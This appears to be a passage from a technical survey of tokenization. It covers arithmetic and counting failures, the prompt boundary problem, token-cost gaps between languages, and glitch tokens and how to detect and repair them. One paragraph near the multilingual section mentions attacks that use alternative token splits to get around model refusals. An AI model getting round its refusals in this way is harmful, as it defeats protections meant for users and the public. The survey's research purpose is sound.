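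Counting is hard for models even when the items are clearly separate. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols such as "a, a, a". Each variant was accurate up to some limit and then began guessing, often with round numbers. Gemma 3 27B first failed at 27 items. Reasoning used many more tokens and raised the limits little, if at all. A limit like Gemma's doesn't explain errors on single words such as "strawberry", which has only ten letters. It may help explain a result from SyntaxBench, in which models were given a passage's start and end positions in characters and had to extract it from a document of a few hundred words. The best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time.

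Reasoning helps with some character tasks and hurts others. Larni and colleagues found that turning it on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four examples. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when told to give only the answer, misjudged whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s. With reasoning, the model still often misjudged whether a short string of parentheses was balanced. Letting the model run code is more dependable, because a program counts the characters directly.

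### Digits that fall out of line

Tokenizers split numbers in several ways. GPT-3's tokenizer used whatever number tokens BPE produced, so 710 might have its own token but 711 might not. Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 group digits in threes, starting from the left. Grouping in threes still seems to be in use, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) found that token counts from two Claude models in September 2026 fit the same pattern.

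People group digits from the right, as in 8,492,079,913, so that the last group always holds the ones, tens and hundreds. With grouping from the left, a group's place value depends on how many digits come after it. One of Zheng and colleagues' test problems shows the consequences:

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
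| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

On the right, each group of the answer is the sum of the groups directly above it, plus any carry. The last column gives 913 + 482 = 1,395, so the model writes 395 and carries 1. The next column to the left gives 79 + 278 + 1 = 358, then 492 + 877 = 1,369, and 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

On the left, adding the columns and carrying between them gives 1336, 935, 839 and 5. The digits are correct and in order, but the answer has eleven digits instead of ten, so its tokens have to be 133, 693, 583 and 95. The second token combines the last digit of 1336 with the first two of 935, and the next two tokens also combine digits from adjacent columns.

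Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how much grouping digits from the left hurt arithmetic in OpenAI's 2023 models. The interface accepted only text, so they forced grouping from the right by putting commas in the numbers. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well, so the gain probably didn't come from commas being common in training text. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the extra computation that added tokens give the model probably doesn't explain the gain either.

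When the answer had more digits than either number being added, as in the example above, GPT-3.5's accuracy with grouping from the left was 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is where the answer's second token begins, like the 6 left over from 1336 in the example. Having more carries, which makes a sum harder for people, had no clear effect on accuracy.

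Misalignment did not always hurt accuracy, however. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers added, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 problems right, even though the two numbers had different lengths in two thirds of them and so did not line up. The model had evidently learned to handle that case. When the answer was longer than both numbers, which was harder, the model could still do well if it first saw examples that rewrote the problem with commas. It then did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas.

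Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens directly instead of adding commas to the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 36.5% of ten-digit additions and subtractions with its usual grouping and 70.2% when the digits were grouped from the right. The digits and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could already solve many of the problems it got wrong with its usual grouping.

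Unusual splits also improved results on some tasks without numbers. With single-character tokens, the model's accuracy at choosing the right description of a program from four options rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, and its score for inventing phrases to fit an acronym rose from 49.7 to 57.4. The researchers chose these tasks because they expected spelling to matter. On most standard benchmarks, the unusual splits lowered scores.

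Better digit grouping would not fix all arithmetic errors. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, so no token can straddle two columns. Yet when Sato tested every multiplication in order of size, the 72-billion-parameter version made its first mistake once one of the numbers reached 43. GPT-5.2 got every product of numbers up to 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. If it groups digits as GPT-4 did, the correct answer splits into 104 and 14, and the last digit of the first token is off by one. Singh and Strouse found nearly all of GPT-3.5's remaining errors in the last digit of a token, though the single GPT-5.2 example proves little. A calculator avoids such mistakes if the model uses it.

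### Prompts that stop mid-word

The tokenizer processes a prompt before the model writes anything, so the prompt always ends at the end of a token. If the text stops partway through what would normally be one token, the model receives a sequence that training did not prepare it to continue. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this "prompt boundary problem" in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*.

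Their example uses OLMo2-1B, a small open model, and the prompt "Hello wor", which the tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". A person would expect "ld" next. But the tokenizer always encodes "Hello world" as "Hello" and " world", so "ld" never followed " wor" in training, and the model gives it a probability of about 0.05%. Given only "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%, so typing half the word makes the intended text about 60 times less likely. If the model takes the most likely token at each step, it writes "Hello worl,".

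The model's prediction makes sense given its training, because the tokenizer would have encoded "world" with the " world" token. Seeing " wor" is therefore evidence that the word is something else. This evidence is misleading here only because the user stopped typing mid-word.

A space at the end of a prompt can cause the same trouble, because the usual next token already includes the space. Programmers run into it when they ask for a completion in the middle of a variable name. In Chinese and Japanese, which are written without spaces between words, a token can cover several words, so the problem can occur even when the prompt ends with a complete word. It is less of an issue in chat, where special tokens separate the user's message from the reply.

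Token healing is a simple fix. The software removes the last token or the last few, then lets the model generate again, allowing only tokens that match the removed text. In the example, it goes back to "Hello" and requires the continuation to start with " wor", which makes " world" available again. This is only an approximation, because the software may not go back far enough and it picks each token without checking how likely the rest of the typed text is to follow.

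Exact methods calculate the probability that the user wanted in the first place:

P(continuation given prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + continuation) / P(text starts with prompt)

Suppose only three tokens can follow "Hello" and match " wor". They are " world" at 3%, as above, " work" at 0.6% and " worth" at 0.4%, for a total of 4%. The last two figures are made up. The probability that the next letter is l is then 3/4, or 75%, with 15% for k and 10% for t.

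A full calculation must also include every alternative segmentation of the prompt, and there are far too many to process. Hayase and colleagues therefore discard every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. With BPE, checking each pair of neighboring tokens is enough to identify these sequences. Only one segmentation remains except near the end of the prompt, so the model has little extra to process. In their test, the method needed an average of 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary generation, while keeping all the sequences would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰.

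The software can then pick one of the remaining sequences according to its probability and continue generating normally. It can also repeat the calculation after every byte, which is slower but lets an ordinary BPE model generate text one byte at a time. Either way, the results match the model's probabilities, except for any probability it assigns to sequences the tokenizer never produces.

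## Differences between languages in token count and reliability

Many tokenizers learned their merges mostly from English text, so the same sentence usually takes more tokens in another language. Because companies charge by the token and models limit the number of tokens they process at once, people using other languages usually pay more for the same text and can fit less of it in the context window. Whether the extra tokens also make models less accurate is harder to establish.

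### Why other languages take more tokens

In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) compares how OpenAI's GPT-6.1 tokenizes "meeting" and its Swedish counterpart, "mötet". The model's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries includes "meeting", but "mötet" was too rare in the corpus to get an entry, so the tokenizer splits it into "mö" and "tet".

Byte-level BPE can merge English letters into words right away because each letter is one byte. In many other scripts, each character takes several bytes. A character in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three, so BPE needs two merges to build it. If the corpus contains little Amharic, the tokenizer may never learn some of these merges, and a single character can take up to three tokens.

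Sharing a script with a larger language helps lower a language's token count. Asturian has few speakers and does not appear in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, but it benefits from its Latin letters and similarity to Italian, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026). Camara (2026) found in *Inherited Weights* that for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, a vocabulary built from Portuguese needed fewer tokens than any of the global tokenizers tested. For Guarani and Quechua, it reduced the gap by about 24%.

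English dominance is only one cause of these differences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett and colleagues, 2025) describes about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each trained on a single language. Some languages needed many more tokens than others even when the tokenizers had the same vocabulary size and comparable training text. Languages also differ in length when a model reads raw bytes. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese.

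### One sentence in two languages

A tokenizer has token parity between two languages if it turns the same content into about the same number of tokens in both. The usual measure is the token premium:

premium of language A = tokens for a text in A / tokens for the same text in English

A premium of 1 means that a text takes as many tokens as its English version. To measure the premium, researchers need texts that exist in many languages. Camara used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, with seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. Amharic had a premium of 10 with older tokenizers and 6.8 with the newest commercial one.

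The declaration's first article begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." In Amharic this is "የሰው ልጅ ሁሉ ሲወለድ ነጻና በክብርና በመብትም እኩልነት ያለው ነው።" The Amharic sentence has 44 characters and the English has 63, but the Amharic takes up 114 bytes and the English only 63. A tokenizer with an entry for every word in the English sentence encodes that sentence in 13 tokens, including one for the period. At a premium of 6.8, the Amharic version takes about 88. The table compares the practical effects for the two sentences, using round numbers for the price, speed and size limit.

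| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 13 | 88 |
| Cost of sending a million copies, at $5 per million tokens | $65 | $440 |
| Time for a model to write it, at 50 tokens a second | 0.3 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Copies that fit in a limit of 200,000 tokens | 15,400 | 2,300 |

The delay is worse for output than for input, because a model generates output one token at a time but can process the tokens of a prompt together. The limit in the last row is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. A smaller usable context can lower quality even if the model handles the language well. IT之家 relays an example from a co-founder of Activate AI, an Indian investment fund: an AI tutor needs a record of a student's earlier mistakes and lessons, and this history fills the context window sooner in a language with a high premium.

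### The gaps since 2023

Petrov and colleagues found that the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 2.6 times for Bulgarian, 3 times for Arabic and up to 15 times for Shan, a language of Myanmar. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, found that when services charge by the token, the speakers who are overcharged often live in regions where the services are already less affordable.

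Vocabularies have grown since then. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, compared 24 tokenizers on 15 languages and found that the gaps narrowed as vocabularies got larger. Large gaps remain, however. On October 28, 2026, the news outlet Rest of World reported a study that a research coalition on language fairness in AI had published the month before. According to IT之家's summary, even among the 20 most used languages online, the language that needed the most tokens took 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one that needed the fewest. Across 200 languages, the gap reached 17 times in one model. These figures use the language that needs the fewest tokens as the baseline, while Petrov and colleagues used English, so the increase from their figure of 15 doesn't show that the gap has widened.

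Speakers of well-resourced languages other than English also pay more. Silfverström sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve of the newest models from nine companies and counted the billed tokens. Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English, depending on the model, and Finnish took up to twice as many.

### A new tokenizer at the same price

Token counts can also change between model versions. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) believes it was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice*, that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text" but can produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input.

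The price per token stayed the same, so the price of a given text rose. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Their costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts. The tokenizer may not account for all of the increase, because Anthropic said the new model also thinks more at higher effort settings.

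The increase was uneven across languages. AI Beat (2026) cites independent measurements in which English prose took about 1.20 times as many tokens as before, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean barely changed. A change like this improves token parity without helping anyone, because users of languages that need more tokens benefit only if their own token counts fall. Suppose a Japanese text used to take 1.5 times as many tokens as its English version. If the English count rises by 20% and the Japanese count stays the same, the ratio falls to 1.25, but the Japanese user pays the same as before.

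### Token counts and accuracy

Models tend to do worse in languages that take more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports this pattern for 16 African languages. All 50 of its fitted slopes between tokens per word and test scores were negative, although only 12 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But languages with high token counts also tend to have little training text, which would lower scores with any tokenizer. Chiu also found the link between tokenizer measures and model performance unclear.

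Separating the two causes requires a controlled comparison like TokSuite's. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a larger one in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, training 123 models with 54 tokenizers. They built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. In the main comparison, every model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on about 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture of 31 languages, math and code. They then measured bits per byte (lower is better) on the same sentences in each language.

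Language accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte, and the tokenizer for very little. That figure overstates the differences between languages, because a script that uses three bytes per character spreads the same prediction error over more bytes. Comparisons within one language avoid this problem, and in all 31 languages, switching tokenizers changed the results more than retraining from different random starting values did.

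The effect was generally larger for languages with less training text. The spread in a language's bits per byte across the 54 tokenizers had a Spearman correlation of −0.52 with the language's share of the model's training data. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones.) Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share of the data and the largest spread. The correlation was −0.69 when the researchers excluded Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. Script could still explain part of the correlation, since the languages with less data also tend to use different writing systems.

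Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language, so an average over languages can hide large gains and losses. Measuring tokenizers separately for each language also made their results easier to predict. A simple statistical model used nine measures, such as tokens per word, to predict which of two new tokenizers would have the better average bits per byte. It was right 73.5% of the time when each measure was a single value per tokenizer, and 89% of the time when the measures were computed for each language. This doesn't contradict Lopardo and colleagues, who found no reliable predictor, because they were trying to predict benchmark scores.

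### Giving a language more of the vocabulary

A language can take too many tokens because the tokenizer's corpus contains too little of it. Meister and colleagues found that adding more text in that language helps up to a point. Leaving a language out of the corpus raised its bits per byte in all 31 languages. Expanding the corpus from six languages to all 31 improved the results for 30 of them, and the change for English was within the noise.

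Shifting the tokenizer's corpus further toward languages with little text made results worse. In five pairs of tokenizers, the researchers compared a baseline corpus, which gave each language a share proportional to its available text, with one that gave every language except English an equal share. In all five pairs, equal shares raised the average bits per byte for the 15 languages with the smallest baseline shares, even though those languages now had more of the corpus. The researchers also tried an inverted allocation, in which languages with the least model training data got the most of the tokenizer's corpus. Tamil received the largest share and had the largest increase in bits per byte, 0.267.

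Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text in these languages to train the embeddings of the added tokens. Suppose, for example, that a model's training data includes 10 million tokens of a language, drawn from 1,000 vocabulary entries. Each entry then appears 10,000 times on average. If a new tokenizer has 10,000 entries for the language and therefore encodes the same text in 5 million tokens, each entry appears only 500 times on average.

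The head start in bits per byte that Schaeffer and Koyejo found can't easily explain this result. When vocabulary size is fixed, the tokenizer that needs fewer tokens gets the head start. The extra Tamil entries should therefore have given the inverted allocation an advantage on Tamil, but the model still did worse after training.

Repeating the training data made the problem worse. The models went through their training text two to three times, which is common when text in a language is scarce. When Meister and colleagues used enough text to avoid repetition, Tamil's increase fell to 0.14, and the smaller languages no longer lost the most.

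Equalizing token counts is not a safe remedy by itself, because giving a language a larger share of the vocabulary can reduce the number of tokens its text needs while making the model worse at predicting that text. The experiment used only one vocabulary size, about 128,000 entries, and far less training text than commercial models use. With trillions of training tokens, the added entries might appear often enough for a model to learn them. Meister and colleagues recommend starting from proportional shares and testing any departure from them separately for each language.

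Collecting more text addresses the suspected cause directly. *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment published by the Gates Foundation in September 2026, calls for gathering language data with consent and opening it to all developers. But new data can't shorten the token sequences of a model whose vocabulary is already fixed. According to IT之家, the head of the company Maya Research argued that better data would improve quality and falling prices would reduce the cost, but that closing the gap in token counts would require redesigned tokenizers.

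### Alternative segmentations outside English

A model's tolerance of unusual splits also depends on the language. Models handle unusual splits of English text fairly well on many tasks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested whether this extends to 27 languages, using three instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks covering math, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

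They kept the text of each prompt the same but split all of it, including the instruction and answer options, into different tokens. In one condition, they chose a segmentation uniformly at random from all possible ones and averaged the results of five draws. In the other, they split the text into single characters. The table shows each model's average score with the canonical segmentation and the percentage of that score it lost with the alternative segmentations.

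| Model | Canonical score | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits reduced Llama's score on math problems from 62.6 to about 45. English scores were comparatively stable as the splits became finer, while scores in German, French and Portuguese fell much more. All three languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text, so unfamiliar scripts can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages with more tokens per word in their canonical segmentation were more sensitive. Individual English questions with more tokens per word were also more sensitive, even after the researchers accounted for whether the model had answered them correctly with the canonical segmentation.

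The 27 languages exclude some of the worst served. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, among them Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters, which leaves few alternative segmentations to test. The losses are also a poor guide to everyday use, where the software supplies the canonical segmentation. They matter more when a developer modifies a tokenizer after training, for example to remove unused entries or add a language, because the model then receives familiar text in unfamiliar pieces. Typos can have a similar effect in ordinary use, and they too hurt TokSuite's models more outside English.

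These results don't show that safety differs between languages, because the benchmarks measure whether models answer ordinary questions correctly, not whether they refuse harmful ones. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that attacks using alternative segmentations to get around refusals had been demonstrated only in English. Such attacks could work better in other languages if refusals there depend more on the usual tokens. They could also work worse, because a model that understands less of a request is less able to give a useful answer. Mixing languages within a request can also weaken refusals, but it changes the text as well as the tokens.

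## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model barely learned

In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and answered "distribute" when asked to. The string was a single entry in the model's vocabulary, but it appeared so rarely in the training data that the model never learned what it stood for. Researchers call entries that cause this kind of behavior glitch tokens.

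### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident while grouping the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related words. They looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, expecting a word typical of that cluster, but the same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, these tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings.

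To find more, the researchers asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it repeated all but a few thousand. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They called 241 of these "merely confused", and most of those were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". About 133 were "truly weird". ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and stalled on many others. GPT-3 replied that it couldn't hear the question, insulted the user or spelled out an unrelated word.

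GPT-3 also gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens were almost equally likely, so rounding errors determined which one the model chose. By February 14, 2023, ChatGPT no longer had the problem, but GPT-3 still did.

The name belongs to a Reddit user who posted often in a forum where members count upward, one number per post. Other strings on the list seem to come from the software behind online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline") and from game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that such text was in the tokenizer's corpus but mostly missing from the more carefully selected text used to train the model.

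### Frequent for the tokenizer, rare for the model

On this account, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is an under-trained token. Training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears in the text, so the embedding of an absent token stays near its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero under the many training recipes that slightly shrink all weights at every step. When a user later types the string, the model's layers receive an embedding they were never trained to use.

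This explains why the model misreads the string. It also has trouble writing it, for a related reason. To predict the next token, a model compares its internal state, a list of numbers h, with an output embedding for every vocabulary entry. After each prediction, training changes the output embedding of token i by an amount proportional to

−(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its output embedding away from h. Over training, the embeddings of all absent tokens move away from the average h and end up pointing in roughly the same direction. The model learns to give these tokens extremely low scores, even when a user asks it to copy one.

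The training data broadly fits this account. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, searched for GPT-2's glitch tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data. Of 20,610 files, "EngineDebug" appeared in 3 and "EStreamFrame" in none. However, ".[", which was also on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, appeared in 20,604. It mostly came from Wikipedia references, where a period comes just before a bracketed number. The post speculates that the model learns to give such a token little attention because it carries little information about the text that follows. Even if that guess is wrong, the example shows that a low count is not the only cause.

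### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Because untrained output embeddings point the same way, anyone with the model's weights can look for them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, start from entries that are known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and average their output embeddings to get a reference direction u. They then compute the cosine distance between u and the output embedding eᵢ of every other token:

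distance = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If the distance is small, the token may be undertrained. Many models have separate tables for input and output embeddings, and for these Land and Bartolo use a simpler sign, the length of the token's input embedding. If that length is close to zero, the token probably had little training.

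Neither measure has a natural cutoff, so the researchers check the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting. The prompts repeat a token so that, if it were normal, the model would be very likely to produce it again. A suspected token is confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

The method was validated on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Its measures tracked how often a token appeared in that data, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Checking only the top-ranked 2% of tokens also missed little, confirming 175 compared with 191 when all 49,575 were checked.

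| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The best evidence that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data is a comparison of models with the same or nearly the same tokenizer. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which did not meet the strict threshold in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, and it has only 10 confirmed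 glitch tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but trained on other data, and it has more than 170. These models also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what a mismatch would produce.

BPE also creates unused entries because it keeps every intermediate piece it makes on the way to a longer token. To build " practitioner", GPT-2's tokenizer first made " practition", which now appears almost only in misspellings and words broken across lines. Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 has at least 13 entries that ordinary text can't train. Other unused entries are mistakes, such as the more than 1,400 emoji tokens that were manually added to Cohere's Command R models but that the tokenizer never produces.

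### Three other ways to search

Testing every token with a prompt is the most direct way to find glitch tokens, and it needs no access to the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for seven models, including GPT-4, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. The models used three tokenizers with 182,517 vocabulary entries in total. The researchers asked each model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and they found 7,895. The most common symptoms were misspellings and random characters.

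Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter to find glitch tokens without testing every token. They observed that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests samples from each cluster and repeats the process on the suspicious clusters. It used 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains a simple classifier to distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones by the model's internal activations, using a small labeled sample of both. In Llama 2, the activations for the two groups differed most in the later layers, from about the 19th of 32 onward.

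Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over every vocabulary entry v. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, and about 10 bits (with base-2 logarithms) if it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens. GlitchMiner searches for high-entropy tokens without computing the entropy of every token in the vocabulary. It starts from one token and uses the gradient (the direction in which entropy rises fastest) to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. It then tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy.

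| Method | Access needed | Accuracy its developers report |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's method | Embeddings, plus token probabilities for the check | 175 of OLMo's 191 confirmed tokens |
| GlitchHunter | Embeddings and the model's answers | Up to 99% of flagged tokens correct; finds 63% of glitch tokens on average |
| GlitchProber | Internal activations and a labeled sample | F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect |
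| GlitchMiner | Full weights, to compute gradients | 980 glitch tokens in the first 2,000 tested, on average |

These figures aren't comparable, because each team used its own models and its own definition. Wu and colleagues compared three of the methods directly on ten models, letting each method test 2,000 tokens. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's method found 886, and GlitchHunter found only 93. Land and Bartolo's simple embedding measure therefore came close to GlitchMiner's much more elaborate search, and on Qwen2.5 it found slightly more (1,893 against 1,839). GlitchHunter's poor result is hard to reconcile with its developers' figures. A stricter definition may explain part of the difference, since Wu and colleagues counted a token only if the model failed to repeat it in three different prompts.

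Searching by entropy could also miss an important kind of failure, in which the model is confident but wrong. ChatGPT consistently answered "distribute" over many attempts, which suggests this kind of failure.

### How many glitch tokens do current models have?

The most recent counts are from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models on the same three tasks Li and colleagues used. The table shows six of the models.

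| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 29,451 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 36,045 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 | 48,287 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 20,444 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 15,878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 22,026 |

By this definition, an average of 15% of the vocabulary is glitchy, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo usually found. The definition accounts for most of the difference. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues count 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The gap is proportionally even larger for Llama 2. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens in the 7B model, and Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 in its chat version just by asking it to repeat each token.

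The broad definition includes many tokens that reveal only ordinary model weaknesses. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens that Tang and colleagues count fail only the length task, and models often miscount letters even in tokens they otherwise handle well. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures do depend on the token, but a long or unusual token can be hard to count without being under-trained. Fragments like "ignty" also fail the repetition task, though a model may handle them well as part of a word. The large counts are best read as the number of tokens a model handles unreliably in isolation, only a small fraction of which are likely to behave like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

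Larger models do somewhat better. Llama-3.1-70B fails on 28% fewer tokens than the 8B model, which uses the same tokenizer. The evidence for closed models is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report describes an endless repetition loop, which can have other causes.

### Repairing a model by splitting the token

Stopping the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens can break normal tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the BPE merge that creates each glitch token, so that the string would reach the model in smaller pieces. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed about 12,000 glitch tokens but broke about 14,200 normal ones that had needed the glitch tokens as building blocks. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without that merge, it split "Infrastructure" into three tokens,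 and the model failed the tests on it.

GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer or the model's weights. Each time a listed glitch token appears, the software replaces its ID with the IDs of several normal tokens that spell the same string. The method depends on models' ability to handle alternative segmentations, which varies from one split to another, so most of the work is choosing a good split for each glitch token in advance.

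The software first lists ways to spell the string with normal tokens and ranks them with a quick estimate of how likely each is to fail. It then tests up to eight candidates. A candidate must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test, after which 12 further test prompts determine its score:

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)

"Fixed" is the number of prompts that the model failed with the glitch token and passes with the new split, and "broken" is the reverse. Suppose the model passed 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A split into three tokens that fixes 6 prompts and breaks none scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. Another three-token split that fixes 7 but breaks 1 scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.078. The software picks the first because the formula penalizes new failures heavily. The best candidate must score above 0.05 and pass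 four more prompts before the software adds it to the table of replacements.

On the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens (range 81% to 91%), reducing the average share of glitchy entries from 14.9% to 2.3%. Three methods that alter the model itself did worse in the same test. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component, repaired 71%. GlitchEdit, which rewrites embeddings, repaired 58%, and GlitchProber, which corrects activations, repaired 25%. Zhang and colleagues had reported that GlitchProber repaired 50% on their own five models.

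No normal token got worse, because the test checks tokens one at a time and GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token. Side effects could still appear in longer text that contains a replaced token. Tang and colleagues looked for them with questions about the words around a replaced token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On four standard benchmarks, GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 items across the ten models. Five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong.

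The replacement table takes between 20 minutes and about two hours to build on eight A100 processors and slows the model by less than 0.1% on average. Developers have to rebuild it whenever they change the model. The method can't repair about 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and very short strings that no combination of normal tokens can spell. It also works only on input, so it doesn't stop a model from producing glitch tokens.

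Glitch tokens are simpler to prevent in a new model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, processing both the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Byte-level models avoid rare vocabulary entries almost entirely.

### What vocabularies reveal about training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, but many publish their tokenizers. Every long vocabulary entry was a frequent string in the tokenizer's corpus. If the model barely learned an entry, that string was probably rare in the model's training text.

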